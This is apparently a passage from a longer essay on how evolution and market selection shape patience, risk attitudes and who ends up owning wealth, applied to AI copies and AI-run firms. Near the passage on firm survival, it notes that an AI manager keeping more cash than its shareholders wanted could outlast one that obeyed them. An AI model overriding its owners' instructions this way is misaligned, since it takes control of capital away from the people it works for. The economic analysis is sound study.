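Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concluded that natural selection favours individuals who are less averse to independent risk than to shared risk. When all risk is independent, the type with the most expected offspring wins. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, gives a formula for mixed cases. One first averages over the members' separate outcomes within each environment, such as a good year or a bad year. The growth rate is then the expected logarithm of those averages:

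G = Σ π_s ln(m_s),

where π_s is the probability of environment s and m_s is the average factor by which members grow in it.

By the formula, even a little independence among members can turn shrinkage into growth. Suppose that in each round nine in ten members have the same outcome and the tenth has the opposite one. The average factor is then 2.02 in good rounds and 0.58 in bad ones, so the lineage grows by 8% a round instead of shrinking by 6%. It shrinks only if more than about 96% of its members succeed or fail together.

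Separate fortunes don't automatically get the full benefit of spreading risk. In a growing population, each new individual takes a fresh gamble, so the number of gambles rises with the size of the lineage. Wealth can instead become concentrated among a few owners. Suppose 27,000 gamblers each bet everything they have on their own coin flip, with a 60% chance of doubling their money and a 40% chance of losing it. If they keep their own winnings and continue betting everything, only about one will have any money after twenty flips. If they pool the money after each flip and divide it equally, their total wealth grows by about 20% a flip. A firm with a common treasury can do this easily, while unrelated owners would need insurance or shares in one another's businesses.

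### Sudden losses

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a continuous-time model by Robatto and Szentes in which the contrast between shared and independent risk disappears. If a whole lineage grows at 10% a year half the time and 2% the rest, its long-run growth rate is the average, 6%. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, found that the contrast generally returns when birth or death rates depend on age, although some shared risks then raise growth instead of lowering it.

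*On the biological foundation of risk preferences* distinguishes shared changes in birth and death rates from disasters that suddenly cut the population. The same distinction should apply to capital. A shared spell of low profits lowers long-run growth only through its effect on the average profit rate, whereas a shared crash lowers growth by more than the average loss.

Robson and Robalino consider a catastrophe that has a 1% chance of happening each year and leaves 3% of a population alive. On average, it kills about 1% of the population a year. But if it strikes everyone at once, it lowers long-run growth by about 3.5 percentage points a year (0.01 × ln 0.03 ≈ −0.035). That would cancel most of the four-point growth gap in the 115-year takeover.

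Selection may not eliminate lineages that take such a risk before growth ends. Suppose a lineage accepts the risk in return for three extra percentage points of annual growth. It will lose to a safer rival in the long run, but it has an even chance of going 69 years without a catastrophe. If it does, its wealth relative to the rival's will have grown about eightfold. If growth is fast and ends at physical limits, a reckless lineage could win because its catastrophe hadn't happened yet.

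Human attitudes give some support to the evolutionary theory. *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) suggested that the theory might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or plague. Robson and Robalino report an experiment by Oprea and Robalino in which participants could earn more by accepting a higher chance of getting nothing. Participants took slightly less risk when the same random draw also decided the payoffs of thirty other people. Other motives could have contributed, although the effect also appeared when a player's choice didn't affect the others' payoffs.

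### Many copies with the same beliefs

A company could run thousands of copies of one AI system and let each manage part of its capital. This would probably spread risk less well than thousands of separate managers would, because the copies share their training and beliefs and so are likely to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the copies pool their results, each copy's return has variance σ², and any two returns have correlation ρ. With n copies, the variance of the pooled return is

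σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

However many copies there are, the variance of their average return never falls below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between any two copies' returns and σ² is the variance of each copy's return. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies spread risk only about as well as ten independent managers. At a correlation of one, they spread it no better than a single copy.

Mistakes matter most when all the copies face the same risk. Suppose every copy wrongly believes that the 60% coin has a 70% chance of heads, and so stakes 40% of its wealth. If the copies bet on separate coins and pool the results, the error does no harm, and their total wealth grows by about 8% a round. If they all bet on the same coin, they slowly go broke.

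The result is worse if the copies wrongly believe the coins are separate. They then have good reason to stake nearly everything, because pooling would protect them if their risks were independent. If there is really only one coin, the first loss ruins them all. This could happen if the copies lend to thousands of different businesses that would all fail in the same recession.

Pooling also can't correct a shared mistake about which side of the coin is more likely. If the chance of heads is really 40% and every copy thinks it is 60%, each stakes 20% of its wealth on heads and loses 4% of its wealth per round on average. If a thousand copies bet on separate coins and pool the results, they will almost certainly lose about 4% in every round.

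A lineage can protect itself by varying its members' behaviour. Robson describes animals whose coats are either white or dark in winter, when snow may or may not fall. If the wrong colour is always fatal, an all-white or all-dark lineage eventually dies out, but one whose members turn white at random half the time keeps half of them every winter. In another example, squirrels must store extra nuts to survive a rare long winter, but gathering them is dangerous. If 1% of winters are long, the lineage grows fastest when 3% of its members prepare for one. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* reaches the same conclusion, that a population needs varied behaviour to survive shared shocks but can safely behave identically if it faces only independent ones.

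A population can also grow faster when its members differ in how cautious they are. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) studies populations whose members choose between shared and independent risks. Long-run growth was highest when some members cared only about the average outcome and others were more cautious than a Kelly bettor. So a lineage of AI copies that all followed the Kelly rule wouldn't necessarily grow fastest.

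A company could give its copies different instructions or different limits on what they may stake. That would be cheap, but it wouldn't remove an error that every copy had inherited from training. Using several independently developed models would protect the company better and make it less dependent on any one AI lineage. Either method may also reduce growth in ordinary years, as it does for the squirrels, so a rival with identical copies could stay ahead until their shared mistake mattered.

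Human owners as a group currently have an advantage here because their beliefs and mistakes differ. They could lose it by relying on the same AI for investment decisions. Zhang, Brennan and Lo (2014), in *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk*, showed that when individuals' risks are highly correlated, selection can appear to act on them as a group, even if each person acts independently. If millions of people followed one model's advice, a single error in the model could shrink all their fortunes at once, even though they owned them separately.

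## Finding who survives when prices respond

Returns may fall when many owners invest, and the price of a bet rises when many traders make it. How fast an owner's wealth grows then depends partly on what everyone else does. Economists have studied who ends up with the wealth in such an economy, first without risk and then with traders who bet against one another.

### The most patient owner

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey considered a society whose members have different discount rates, meaning how much less they value a benefit for each year it is delayed. He conjectured that the society would split into two classes, with the thrifty having everything they could want and the rest living at subsistence level.

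The reasoning starts from how one person spreads consumption over time. If the return on capital, r, is higher than the person's discount rate, ρ, waiting is worthwhile, so they consume less now and more later. If it is lower, they do the reverse. How strongly they respond depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. (Logarithmic utility has γ = 1, and the more cautious utility −1/wealth has γ = 2.) Without risk, the person's consumption grows at the rate

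(r − ρ)/γ.

This is the saving formula from Hanson's singularity paper, solved for growth. With γ = 1, Ada's discount rate is 2% and Ben's is 8%, the same as the shares of their wealth that they spend.

The economist Robert Becker proved a version of Ramsey's conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* (1980). Becker assumed that households live forever, have constant discount rates and foresee wages and returns perfectly. They all earn wages but cannot borrow against future wages, and capital has diminishing returns. In the steady state, the household with the lowest discount rate owns all the capital, and the others live on wages. The return on capital equals that household's discount rate.

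This follows from the growth rule, because nobody's consumption changes in a steady state. Anyone who holds capital must therefore have a discount rate equal to the return. If the return were above the lowest discount rate, the most patient household would keep accumulating capital and push the return down to that rate. At that return, all the others want to consume more than they earn, so they run down their capital until none is left. Becker's theorem describes this end point but not how long an economy takes to reach it.

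Impatient owners who earn no wages have no other income to live on if their wealth shrinks. If the return falls to Ada's discount rate, 2%, her fortune stays constant, while Ben's shrinks by 6% a year and halves every 12 years. If the return stays at 30%, her fortune grows by 28% a year and his by 22%. His fortune still shrinks relative to hers at the same rate, but it grows about 13-fold in the same 12 years.

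A shrinking share of wealth therefore makes Ben poor only if returns fall. Returns in a fully automated economy could be high for a while and then fall when it runs short of land, energy or materials. Owners like Ben would get richer throughout the boom and start getting poorer only when it ended.

### Betting against other traders

When investments are risky, owners also differ in what they bet on. Milton Friedman and other economists argued in the 1950s that competition would favour people who acted on accurate information, because the others would lose their money. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later named this idea the market selection hypothesis. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), they survey the attempts to prove it, including their own.

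Their 1992 model gives each trader a fixed saving rate. In a simple case, two traders bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. One ticket pays a dollar on heads and another pays a dollar on tails. Each round, a trader divides a fraction b of their wealth between the two tickets and consumes the rest. The first trader knows the odds and puts 60% of their investment on heads, while the second puts 70% on heads. The price of the heads ticket is the average of these two percentages, weighted by how much each trader invests, so it costs 65 cents if both invest the same amount.

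Both traders pay the same prices, so prices cancel out when we compare their fortunes. After heads, the ratio of the first fortune to the second is multiplied by 0.6b₁/0.7b₂, and after tails by 0.4b₁/0.3b₂. Taking the average of the logarithms gives the growth gap per round:

Δ = ln(b₁/b₂) + I₂ − I₁.

Here I is the relative entropy of a trader's bets, a measure of how far they are from the true odds:

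I = Σ π_s ln(π_s/a_s),

where π_s is the true probability of outcome s and a_s is the fraction that the trader puts on it. It is zero for the first trader and about 0.023 for the second. So the second trader's mistake costs about as much growth as consuming an extra 2.3% of wealth each round.

A higher saving rate can make up for this error. If the accurate trader keeps 95% of their wealth each round and the other keeps 98%, the thriftier trader gains about 0.9% a round on the accurate one. Starting with half of the total wealth, the thriftier trader holds 90% after about 260 rounds. The heads ticket then costs nearly 70 cents, although it is worth 60.

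Blume and Easley found that if one trader's rule gives the fastest expected growth in wealth share, that trader eventually owns everything. Nobody can beat a trader who saves at the highest rate and applies the Kelly rule to the market by betting in proportion to the true probabilities. But a trader with accurate beliefs and a different attitude to risk would choose other proportions, and can lose everything to someone who saves at the same rate and follows a rule that no rational person would choose.

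The traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a Bayesian statistician's confidence in competing theories changes with the evidence. If the traders save equally, the price therefore converges on the most accurate belief in the market. The price can still be wrong, because selection can't produce a forecast that no trader started with.

### When traders choose how much to save

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, let traders choose their saving as well as their bets. Both assumed complete markets, in which traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible event. They also assumed that total output stays within fixed limits. In the simplest case, with independent random events, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

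s = ln β − I,

where β is the discount factor, the weight that a trader gives to the next period relative to this one. For small discount rates, ln β is about −ρ. The consumption of anyone whose index is below the highest one falls towards zero. Attitudes to risk have no effect on who survives.

The proof compares two traders. Each arranges their spending so that, relative to its price, an extra unit of consumption is equally valuable at every date and in every event. Dividing one trader's condition by the other's removes the prices:

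u′(c_i)/u′(c_j) = constant × (β_j/β_i)^t × P_j/P_i.

Here u′(c) is the value of an extra unit of consumption, and P is the probability a trader assigned in advance to the events that happened. The right side depends only on patience and beliefs. If it grows without limit, an extra unit must become ever more valuable to trader i compared with trader j. Trader j can't consume more than the economy produces, so trader i's consumption must approach zero.

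The 1992 result differs because fixed saving rates prevent traders from saving more to offset slower portfolio growth. A trader with accurate beliefs and an unusual attitude to risk may hold a portfolio that grows more slowly than the Kelly portfolio. If they can choose how much to save, they will save enough to make up the difference.

The traders in these models receive new income in every period, yet most of them end up consuming almost nothing. This happens because complete markets let them sell their future income in advance. Becker's impatient households keep their wages only because nobody will lend against those wages. So people who own little capital would be much safer with an income they couldn't sign away, such as a pension that no lender may seize.

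Blume and Easley consider equally patient traders who all learn the truth by Bayes' rule. Traders with more unknown quantities to estimate learn more slowly, and their share of wealth gradually falls toward zero. With logarithmic utility, one extra quantity reduces a trader's relative wealth by a factor of roughly 100 over the first 10,000 rounds, and by only about another factor of 3 over the next 90,000.

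If several traders tie for the highest index, their shares can swing back and forth forever, and prices never settle. Such ties would be a coincidence among people but might be common among copies of one AI system.

Brad DeLong and three colleagues argued in 1991 that reckless traders could survive as a group even if each one probably fails, because a lucky few would become rich enough to make up for the rest. Blume and Easley show in a simplified model that this depends on taking two limits in the wrong order. With any finite number of traders, the group's share eventually falls to zero. It stays high only if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does. The 27,000 gamblers in the previous section had the same problem, since once too few separate fortunes were left, the group could no longer rely on a lucky few to make up for the rest.

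### How growth changes the winner

Forecasts about automation usually involve an economy that grows enormously, so the assumption of bounded output is a serious limitation. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a growing economy in which some investors are wrong about its growth rate. An investor survives there only by having the lowest survival index, which now depends on γ as well as on patience and accuracy. (A low index is good in this model, whereas a high one is good in Blume and Easley's.)

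Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, gives the formula for a more general model. Without learning or habits, which is Yan's case, it reduces to

κ = ρ + γg + ½(e/σ)²,

where g is the average growth rate of the logarithm of output, σ is the standard deviation of output growth, and e is the investor's error about the growth rate. Muraviev's full formula has a further term, but it is then the same for everyone.

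By the growth rule, the first two terms, ρ + γg, give the return at which a person's consumption grows as fast as the economy. If there is no risk, the person who needs the lowest return keeps investing until the market return falls to that level, and everyone else's consumption then grows more slowly than output. The last term is the cost of making bad bets.

Carla and Dan are investors in an economy where σ is 4%. Carla has a discount rate of 2%, γ = 2 and correct beliefs. Dan has a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1, and he overestimates growth by 0.4 percentage points. His error adds ½(0.4/4)², or 0.5 percentage points, to his index.

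| Average growth of output | Carla's index | Dan's index | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% a year | 2% | 3.5% | Carla |
| 2% a year | 6% | 5.5% | Dan |
| 30% a year | 62% | 33.5% | Dan |

Dan is less patient than Carla and wrong about the economy, but he wins whenever output grows by more than 1.5% a year. Carla expects to be much richer later, when an extra dollar will mean little to her, so she spends more now. Dan's enjoyment of extra consumption fades less as he gets richer, so he is more willing to wait for it.

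Once Dan consumes nearly everything, Carla's share falls each year by the difference between their indices divided by her γ. Her share takes about 280 years to halve at 2% growth and about five years at 30% growth.

This qualifies the claim that the most patient owners win. At 30% growth, one extra unit of γ hurts an owner as much as 30 extra percentage points on the discount rate, so γ could easily matter more than patience during an AI boom. After growth stops, patience would again determine who wins. Economists usually call γ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that the name is misleading here, because γ would have the same effect in an economy with no risk.

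Wanting to keep up with other people can also help an owner survive. In Muraviev's model, investors judge their consumption against a standard that rises with past output. If h is the strength of this habit, it changes the γ in the index to

γ + (1 − γ)h.

An investor with γ = 3 and h = 0.5 therefore has the same index as one with γ = 2 and no such habit. In a growing economy, the habit favours owners who care a lot about status, as long as their γ is above one. If their γ is below one, the habit makes them less likely to survive.

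### How long selection takes

Yan's calibrations show that selection against wrong beliefs is "excessively slow" when investors have the same preferences. The formula suggests why. Suppose two investors share γ = 2 and a discount rate, σ is again 4%, and one of them overestimates growth by a full percentage point. Starting from half of total consumption, that investor takes about 140 years to fall to a tenth. If the error is half a point, the fall takes about 560 years, because its speed depends on the square of the error. Small differences in preferences can easily outweigh such a slow decline, and Yan finds that an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong can then dominate the market.

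Selection is much faster when investors make many separate bets. If the risks are independent, the losses from the errors add up, so someone who is equally wrong about 100 of them falls behind 100 times as fast as someone who is wrong about one. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, calibrated a model with many assets in which an investor who was wrong about expected returns by 20% lost almost 95% of their wealth and consumption in about 25 years. That means falling behind by about 12% a year, three times the growth gap in the 115-year takeover.

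The two findings are compatible, since being wrong about one growth rate costs much less than being wrong about hundreds of shares. Investors can avoid most of the loss from misjudging individual shares by buying an index fund. They may then lose little to better forecasters even if they know nothing about individual companies, but owning the fund doesn't make them save more.

Accuracy doesn't always win in the end, either. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) models two traders with the same preferences but different beliefs. The more accurate trader wins if either output or γ stays within limits. If γ can rise without limit as people get richer, the other trader may keep a lasting share. Even a trader whose share is disappearing can sometimes still affect prices, because prices depend on how much that share fluctuates as well as on its size.

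### Where wrong beliefs can win

Accurate traders gain partly by betting against inaccurate ones, so selection may fail if the market doesn't offer the right bets. Blume and Easley construct an example with one asset, which doubles an investor's money each period. A realist knows this, but an optimist believes the asset triples it. Both traders have γ = ½, so a higher expected return makes them save more. The realist invests 25% of their wealth each period and the optimist invests 37.5%. They earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth relative to the realist's grows by half each period. If they start out equal, the realist has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

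The optimist and the realist are equally patient, but the optimist wins because a false belief leads them to reinvest more. If traders could also buy a contract that paid off when the optimist was wrong, the realist could profit from the mistake, and in a less extreme version of the example the optimist would vanish. The authors admit that the example is contrived. The result also depends on γ. If γ were above one, expecting a high return would make people save less, so excessive pessimism would be the advantage.

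Limits on borrowing can have a similar effect. Rieger (2018), in *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, simulates households that must put up collateral for their loans and finds that some with inaccurate expectations survive. A trader who can't borrow enough to place a ruinous bet keeps some wealth despite their mistaken beliefs.

Selection can fail even in complete markets. In the models above, γ measures both people's dislike of risk and their reluctance to postpone consumption. Recursive preferences separate these traits, so a person can strongly dislike risk and still be very willing to wait for a higher return. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) finds that when two types of trader have such preferences, the less accurate type takes over or the two coexist for broad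 ranges of plausible parameter values. This happens when traders are more averse to risk than standard preferences would imply, given their willingness to postpone consumption.

QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on this result, lists three ways optimism affects wealth. First, an optimist holds more risky assets and so earns a higher average return. Second, the resulting swings in wealth lower its long-run growth, as volatility did for Ada. Third, an optimist who expects high returns and is willing to wait for them saves more. Wrong beliefs help the optimist whenever the first and third effects together outweigh the second.

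Both types can survive because prices depend on who is rich. When one type owns very little, prices mostly reflect the other type's beliefs, so the poorer type thinks many assets are underpriced. If expecting high returns makes the poorer type save more, its share of wealth recovers. Similarly, in Zhang's model, the growth gap between disciplined and emotional traders closed before either group disappeared.

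The failures are alike in that a mistake about returns usually changes how much people save as well as what they buy, and the change in saving can be the larger effect. That fits the claim that those who reinvest most win, but it weakens the idea that they win because they are patient or well informed. A founder who greatly overestimates a business's prospects may reinvest as much as the most patient owner.

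### A portfolio rule that survives

Evolutionary finance studies which rules for dividing up a portfolio survive, without assuming that traders maximise anything. Chen (2024) describes the method in *Evolutionary Finance*. Traders with competing rules set prices together in each period, and the results determine how much money is invested under each rule in the next.

Igor Evstigneev, Thorsten Hens and Klaus Schenk-Hoppé developed much of this field. Blume and Easley report that the three and Rabah Amir studied markets where assets last for one period and traders all reinvest the same fraction of their wealth, dividing it in ways that don't depend on current prices. The surviving rule in these markets is to divide money among assets in proportion to each asset's expected share of total payoffs.

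Suppose one asset yields 80% of all payoffs in half the years and 40% in the other half, and a second asset yields the rest. The first asset's expected share is 60%, so the rule puts 60% of the portfolio into it and 40% into the second. If nearly everyone follows the rule, the first asset also makes up 60% of the market's value.

Suppose a small trader puts 80% into the first asset. The trader's wealth relative to the rest of the market is multiplied by 1.17 in the asset's good years and by 0.83 in its bad ones. The average factor is exactly one, but a good year and a bad year together multiply relative wealth by about 0.97. Any other departure from the rule in this example also has an average factor of one with some variation around it, so a trader who departs from it always falls behind in the long run.

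The rule is practical because a trader needs to estimate only what assets will pay and can ignore what competitors believe. But its success depends on the kind of assets in the market. In *Long-run Heterogeneity in an Exchange Economy with Fixed-Mix Traders*, Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2016) study long-lived assets and traders who all invest in proportion to the dividends they expect. Traders with different beliefs typically coexist, and prices keep fluctuating. The original result also doesn't cover differences in thrift, since all the traders reinvest equally. Blume and Easley's 1992 model suggests that a trader who used a slightly worse rule but reinvested more would win.

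### Which assumptions might hold among AI traders

The 1992 model may be the best guide to AI-run firms whose human owners decide how much money to take out. The owners set the saving rate and the AI chooses the investments, so a firm that pays out a lot can't make up for it unless its AI invests better than its rivals' systems do.

An autonomous economic agent decides both how much to spend and what to buy, so the later models fit it better. Those models also require preferences that stay the same over very long periods. An AI agent could in principle keep one discount rate for centuries, which no person can do. But developers replace their systems often, and a new version may have a different one. The outcome would then depend on the average discount rate over all the versions that had controlled the money.

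It is unclear whether traders' beliefs would differ enough for selection to act on them. If traders run on copies of one model, their shared errors cancel out when we compare their wealth, so selection between them would depend mostly on how much they spend. When beliefs do differ, confidence matters as well as accuracy. In one of Muraviev's examples, an investor who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise outlasts one who trusts it far too much.

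An AI trader also has to pay for the data and computing power that better forecasts require. Blume and Easley cite a model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed ones don't vanish. They also cite Scott Condie's work on traders who plan for the worst case among several possible sets of odds. If the economy as a whole faces risk, these cautious traders vanish when they compete with someone who knows the true odds. An AI agent designed to be cautious in this way might be safe to employ but still lose its capital over time.

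AI could make markets more complete by making it cheap to write and price contracts on very specific events. But an agent that courts don't recognise as a legal person may be unable to make a binding promise to repay a loan. Lenders would then ask for collateral, as in Rieger's model. Insurance also can't be relied on to pay out after a disaster that bankrupts insurers.

The firms that serve their owners best may not last. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its dividends will almost surely fail in finite time. Firms that follow other rules can survive indefinitely and still attract investors. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the old firms that remain after a long time will be ones that didn't maximise profits. An AI manager that kept more cash in the business than its shareholders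 wanted could therefore outlast one that did what they asked.

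## Asking how much patience evolution favours

In most of the market models, patience affects which traders survive, but each trader's discount rate is taken as given. Natural selection may have shaped people's current discount rates, and Hanson expects it to produce much lower rates in future lineages that copy themselves. If Hanson is right, how much people save now is a poor guide to how much their future competitors would save.

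### A birth now or a birth later

A discount rate is in evolutionary equilibrium if no mutation that changed it would spread. Suppose an animal can give up some food this year to have more next year. At some rate of exchange, the swap leaves its expected contribution to later generations unchanged. An animal that demands a better rate turns down swaps that would have increased its contribution, so a slightly more patient mutant would spread. If an animal accepts a worse rate, a slightly less patient mutant would spread.

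The simplest case is a species that reproduces without sex, so every offspring is a copy of its parent. Suppose the population grows by 3% a year and each animal has a 2% chance of dying in any year. An animal that delays a birth by a year may die first, and even if it survives, the birth adds a smaller fraction to the population, which has grown in the meantime. These two effects make the later birth worth about 5% less. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, derive the general rule that the discount rate equals the death rate plus the population growth rate.

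For humans, the rule predicts a low discount rate. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, note that the human population barely grew during almost all of its two million years. They cite estimates that annual mortality among hunter-gatherers ranged from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, while studies of people today have found discount rates as high as 12% to 20%.

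Ronald Fisher had noticed a similar mismatch. *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* recounts that he treated a newborn's life as a loan repaid in offspring, and showed that the loan's interest rate is the population's growth rate. But even the fast-growing populations of thinly settled countries grew more slowly than money invested at interest.

*Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990) applied the idea to saving. In its model, the population grows until the environment can support no more people, and selection favours people who give every generation's welfare per head the same weight. These people follow the "golden rule" of saving, which keeps consumption at the highest level that can be sustained permanently. In standard growth models, the return on capital under this rule equals the economy's growth rate, so an owner must reinvest all income from capital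 to keep a constant share of wealth.

Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that the discount rate in this model equals the long-run population growth rate, which Hansson and Stuart put at between zero and a few per cent a year. They also suggested that harsh climates select for people who work and save more. Collins points out that rich Western countries save much less than the golden rule requires.

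### Half of a daughter

Hansson and Stuart treated children as genetic copies of their parents. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out what changes when a child inherits only half of a parent's genes.

Suppose a mother can spend some money on herself or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds when she is as old as her mother is now. At that age, the daughter can expect to have as many further children as her mother can now. Rogers also assumes they are equally rich, so a dollar helps each equally. But the daughter has only a one-in-two chance of carrying a rare gene that made her mother save. The gene therefore spreads only if the daughter gets more than two dollars for each dollar her mother gives up.

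If a generation lasts T years and the population grows at the rate n, the return at which the mother breaks even is

i = (ln 2)/T + n.

Rogers takes T to be 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, and n to be about zero. This gives a rate of 2.4% a year, close to long-run interest rates. The rate is the same for a grandchild, who carries a quarter of the genes but benefits after twice the delay. If children were exact copies, the ln 2 term would vanish, leaving only population growth.

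The formula describes long delays. Over shorter ones, Rogers finds that young adults should be the least patient, because their remaining fertility is about to decline. A woman of 20 should discount a benefit that arrives in five years by 5.9% a year, but one that arrives in twenty years by only 3.2% a year. Life expectancy makes little difference, because a population that dies young must also have many children to keep its numbers steady, and the two effects nearly cancel.

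Robson and Szentes (2008) showed in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection: Comment* that the 2% figure doesn't follow. A mother of 20 who saves for her newborn daughter's twentieth birthday needs a return of 3.5% a year to double her money. A mother of 30 who saves for her newborn daughter's thirtieth birthday needs only 2.3%. No single market return can make both break even, so most mothers would either save nothing in this way or want to save more. In the paper's own example, mothers make no transfers of this kind, and the return depends on how strongly extra resources improve survival at different ages.

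They also found that Rogers was wrong to assign every child the same value, because some children inherit more than others. In their corrected model, the factor of one half still matters but no longer determines an interest rate by itself.

### Shared disasters and shared savings

Shared risk may explain why people are less patient than the basic rule predicts. A population could grow in most years and occasionally crash, so that its size barely changes in the long run. Someone who has a child this year instead of next year gets ahead of other families by a year's growth. A crash that kills the same fraction of every family leaves that lead intact. Selection therefore favours the level of impatience that suits the growth years, even though average growth is close to zero.

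Robson and Samuelson prove that when such shocks hit all ages equally, the discount rate exceeds the death rate plus population growth. The rare catastrophe described earlier, which leaves 3% of a population alive, would add about 2.5 percentage points to the discount rate. That would explain part of the gap between predicted and observed rates, but nobody knows how often our ancestors' numbers crashed.

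People may be more patient when they save as a group. *A biological theory of social discounting* (Robson and Szentes, 2014) models private saving as evolving through selection among individuals, and public saving through selection among groups. In the model's equilibrium, private capital earns at least two to three percentage points more than public capital, because groups are willing to invest at lower returns. This fits Rogers's reasoning, since a group's next generation can carry all of the group's genes, even though no single child carries all of a parent's. It also suggests that a state could reinvest more than its citizens would on their own, if competition between groups was strong enough to shape how people make public decisions.

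Human patience may not have reached an equilibrium. Stefanski and Trew (2024), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that interest rates have fallen for centuries mainly because selection has favoured patience. More patient people tend to have more children, and patience tends to run in families. Their model, fitted to these facts, reproduces the decline. However, safer loans could also have lowered interest rates, and having more children doesn't necessarily give a family a larger share of wealth, because parents usually divide their fortunes among their children.

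### Farmers and sheriffs

Patience can also make people easier to threaten. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a farmer decides how much of a bushel of wheat to plant. A sheriff who meets the farmer can spend wheat on the means to punish, and then demands a payment at harvest. If the farmer refuses, the punishment comes one period later. An impatient farmer cares little about later losses and will agree only to a small payment, so the sheriff, who can see how patient the farmer is, demands less.

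Impatient farmers plant less and so harvest less, but a little impatience only slightly reduces their net harvest, meaning the harvest minus the wheat planted. Suppose that output rises with the square root of the wheat planted, and that a farmer values the next period at 80% of the present one. By the game's formulas, this farmer's net harvest is only 4% smaller than a fully patient farmer's, but the sheriff demands 36% less from this farmer than from the patient one.

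In the model, selection favours impatient farmers when sheriffs are common and patient farmers when sheriffs are rare. Under some conditions, the population settles at a point where impatient farmers survive indefinitely. Sheriffs meanwhile evolve towards complete patience, because those who invest more in threats collect more. The population would be better off with patient farmers and impatient sheriffs, since farmers' investments produce wheat and sheriffs' investments only help to take it.

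The sheriff's demand doesn't depend on how much the farmer has produced, so the game isn't about the theft of savings. The farmer's only protection is being visibly unconcerned about later punishment. Levine and colleagues show that impatience can't survive in such games unless other players can observe it.

Software might meet this condition better than people. If rivals could inspect an AI agent's code or experiment on a copy of it, they might learn exactly how much it cared about future losses. But an agent that could prove it never gives in to threats would get the same protection without saving less.

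### Lineages that copy themselves whole

In *Evolved Preferences*, the 1997 mailing-list post mentioned earlier, Hanson drew a prediction from these models. Sex is one way of combining good designs from two parents, and it costs each parent half of the genetic stake in a child. Once lineages can exchange information by other means, those that copy themselves whole should win because they have longer time horizons. Hanson expected a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", and added in a later message that they would grow as fast as possible. (The post credits the factor of two per generation to Hansson and Stuart, but the result is Rogers's.)

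The prediction also relied on Blume and Easley's 1992 model. Hanson's *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences* (2003) cited their later work to suggest that our descendants won't discount future consumption at all. That goes further than the theorems, which favour the most patient trader in the market, however impatient that trader is. Patience can also matter less than other preferences while the economy is growing quickly, as Yan's model showed.

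In *Re: Evolved Preferences*, Peter McCluskey (1997) objected that DNA has always been able to reproduce without sex. Sex takes more resources, but it evolved because it produces better adaptation, and McCluskey saw no reason to expect a permanent move away from it. He also doubted that someone who had already made a thousand copies of themselves would care more about the next copy than about a second, unique child. Even a trillion copies might have no influence on society if their owner kept most of them isolated for experiments.

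Hanson replied that for most of history, organisms had little to invest in except children, so a longer horizon brought them no advantage, but people can now hold assets for their descendants. He added that emulations and AIs may be able to trade designs for their components on a huge scale, which would give them the benefits of sex without its drawback.

This answers McCluskey's main objection if a lineage can acquire new skills without changing how it spends. An AI agent could in principle buy a better forecasting program and keep its goals, whereas a child can't choose which half of a parent's genes to inherit. Keeping the same goals would be harder if developers could improve the agent only by retraining the whole system, since that might change its goals too.

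Robson and colleagues find that sexual reproduction may make a species more patient. In their model, parents divide resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Because a child carries only half of a parent's genes, sexual parents keep more for themselves and live longer, and adults who are likely to survive have more reason to wait. Reproducing by whole copies would therefore tend to make a lineage less patient. Parents in this model can't build up a fortune for their children's adulthood, so it may have little bearing on owners of capital. But it shows that removing the factor of one half need not lower the discount rate.

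A copying lineage would still discount for population growth. If AI copies multiply by 30% a year, one extra copy now is worth 1.3 extra copies next year, so the lineage should refuse any investment that returns less than 30%. "Very patient" can therefore only mean willing to invest at any return above the competition's growth rate. If enough lineages behaved like this, they would push the return on capital down to the growth rate, as under the golden rule. The share of total wealth held by an owner who spent 3% of their wealth each year would then halve every 23 years.

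### Why nobody has bought the future already

Returns on capital have long been well above the growth rate of the economy. Hanson returned to the subject in 2018 in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, asking why nobody takes more advantage of this. If the gap is three percentage points, a small fund that reinvests everything multiplies its share of the world's wealth about twentyfold in a century. Individuals die and can't control what their heirs do, but this should be less of a problem for religions, firms and nations, which have long competed for influence over the future.

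The post offers three explanations:

- Genes may still control culture. People would then discount by about half per generation, as Rogers calculated, and the organisations they run would do the same.
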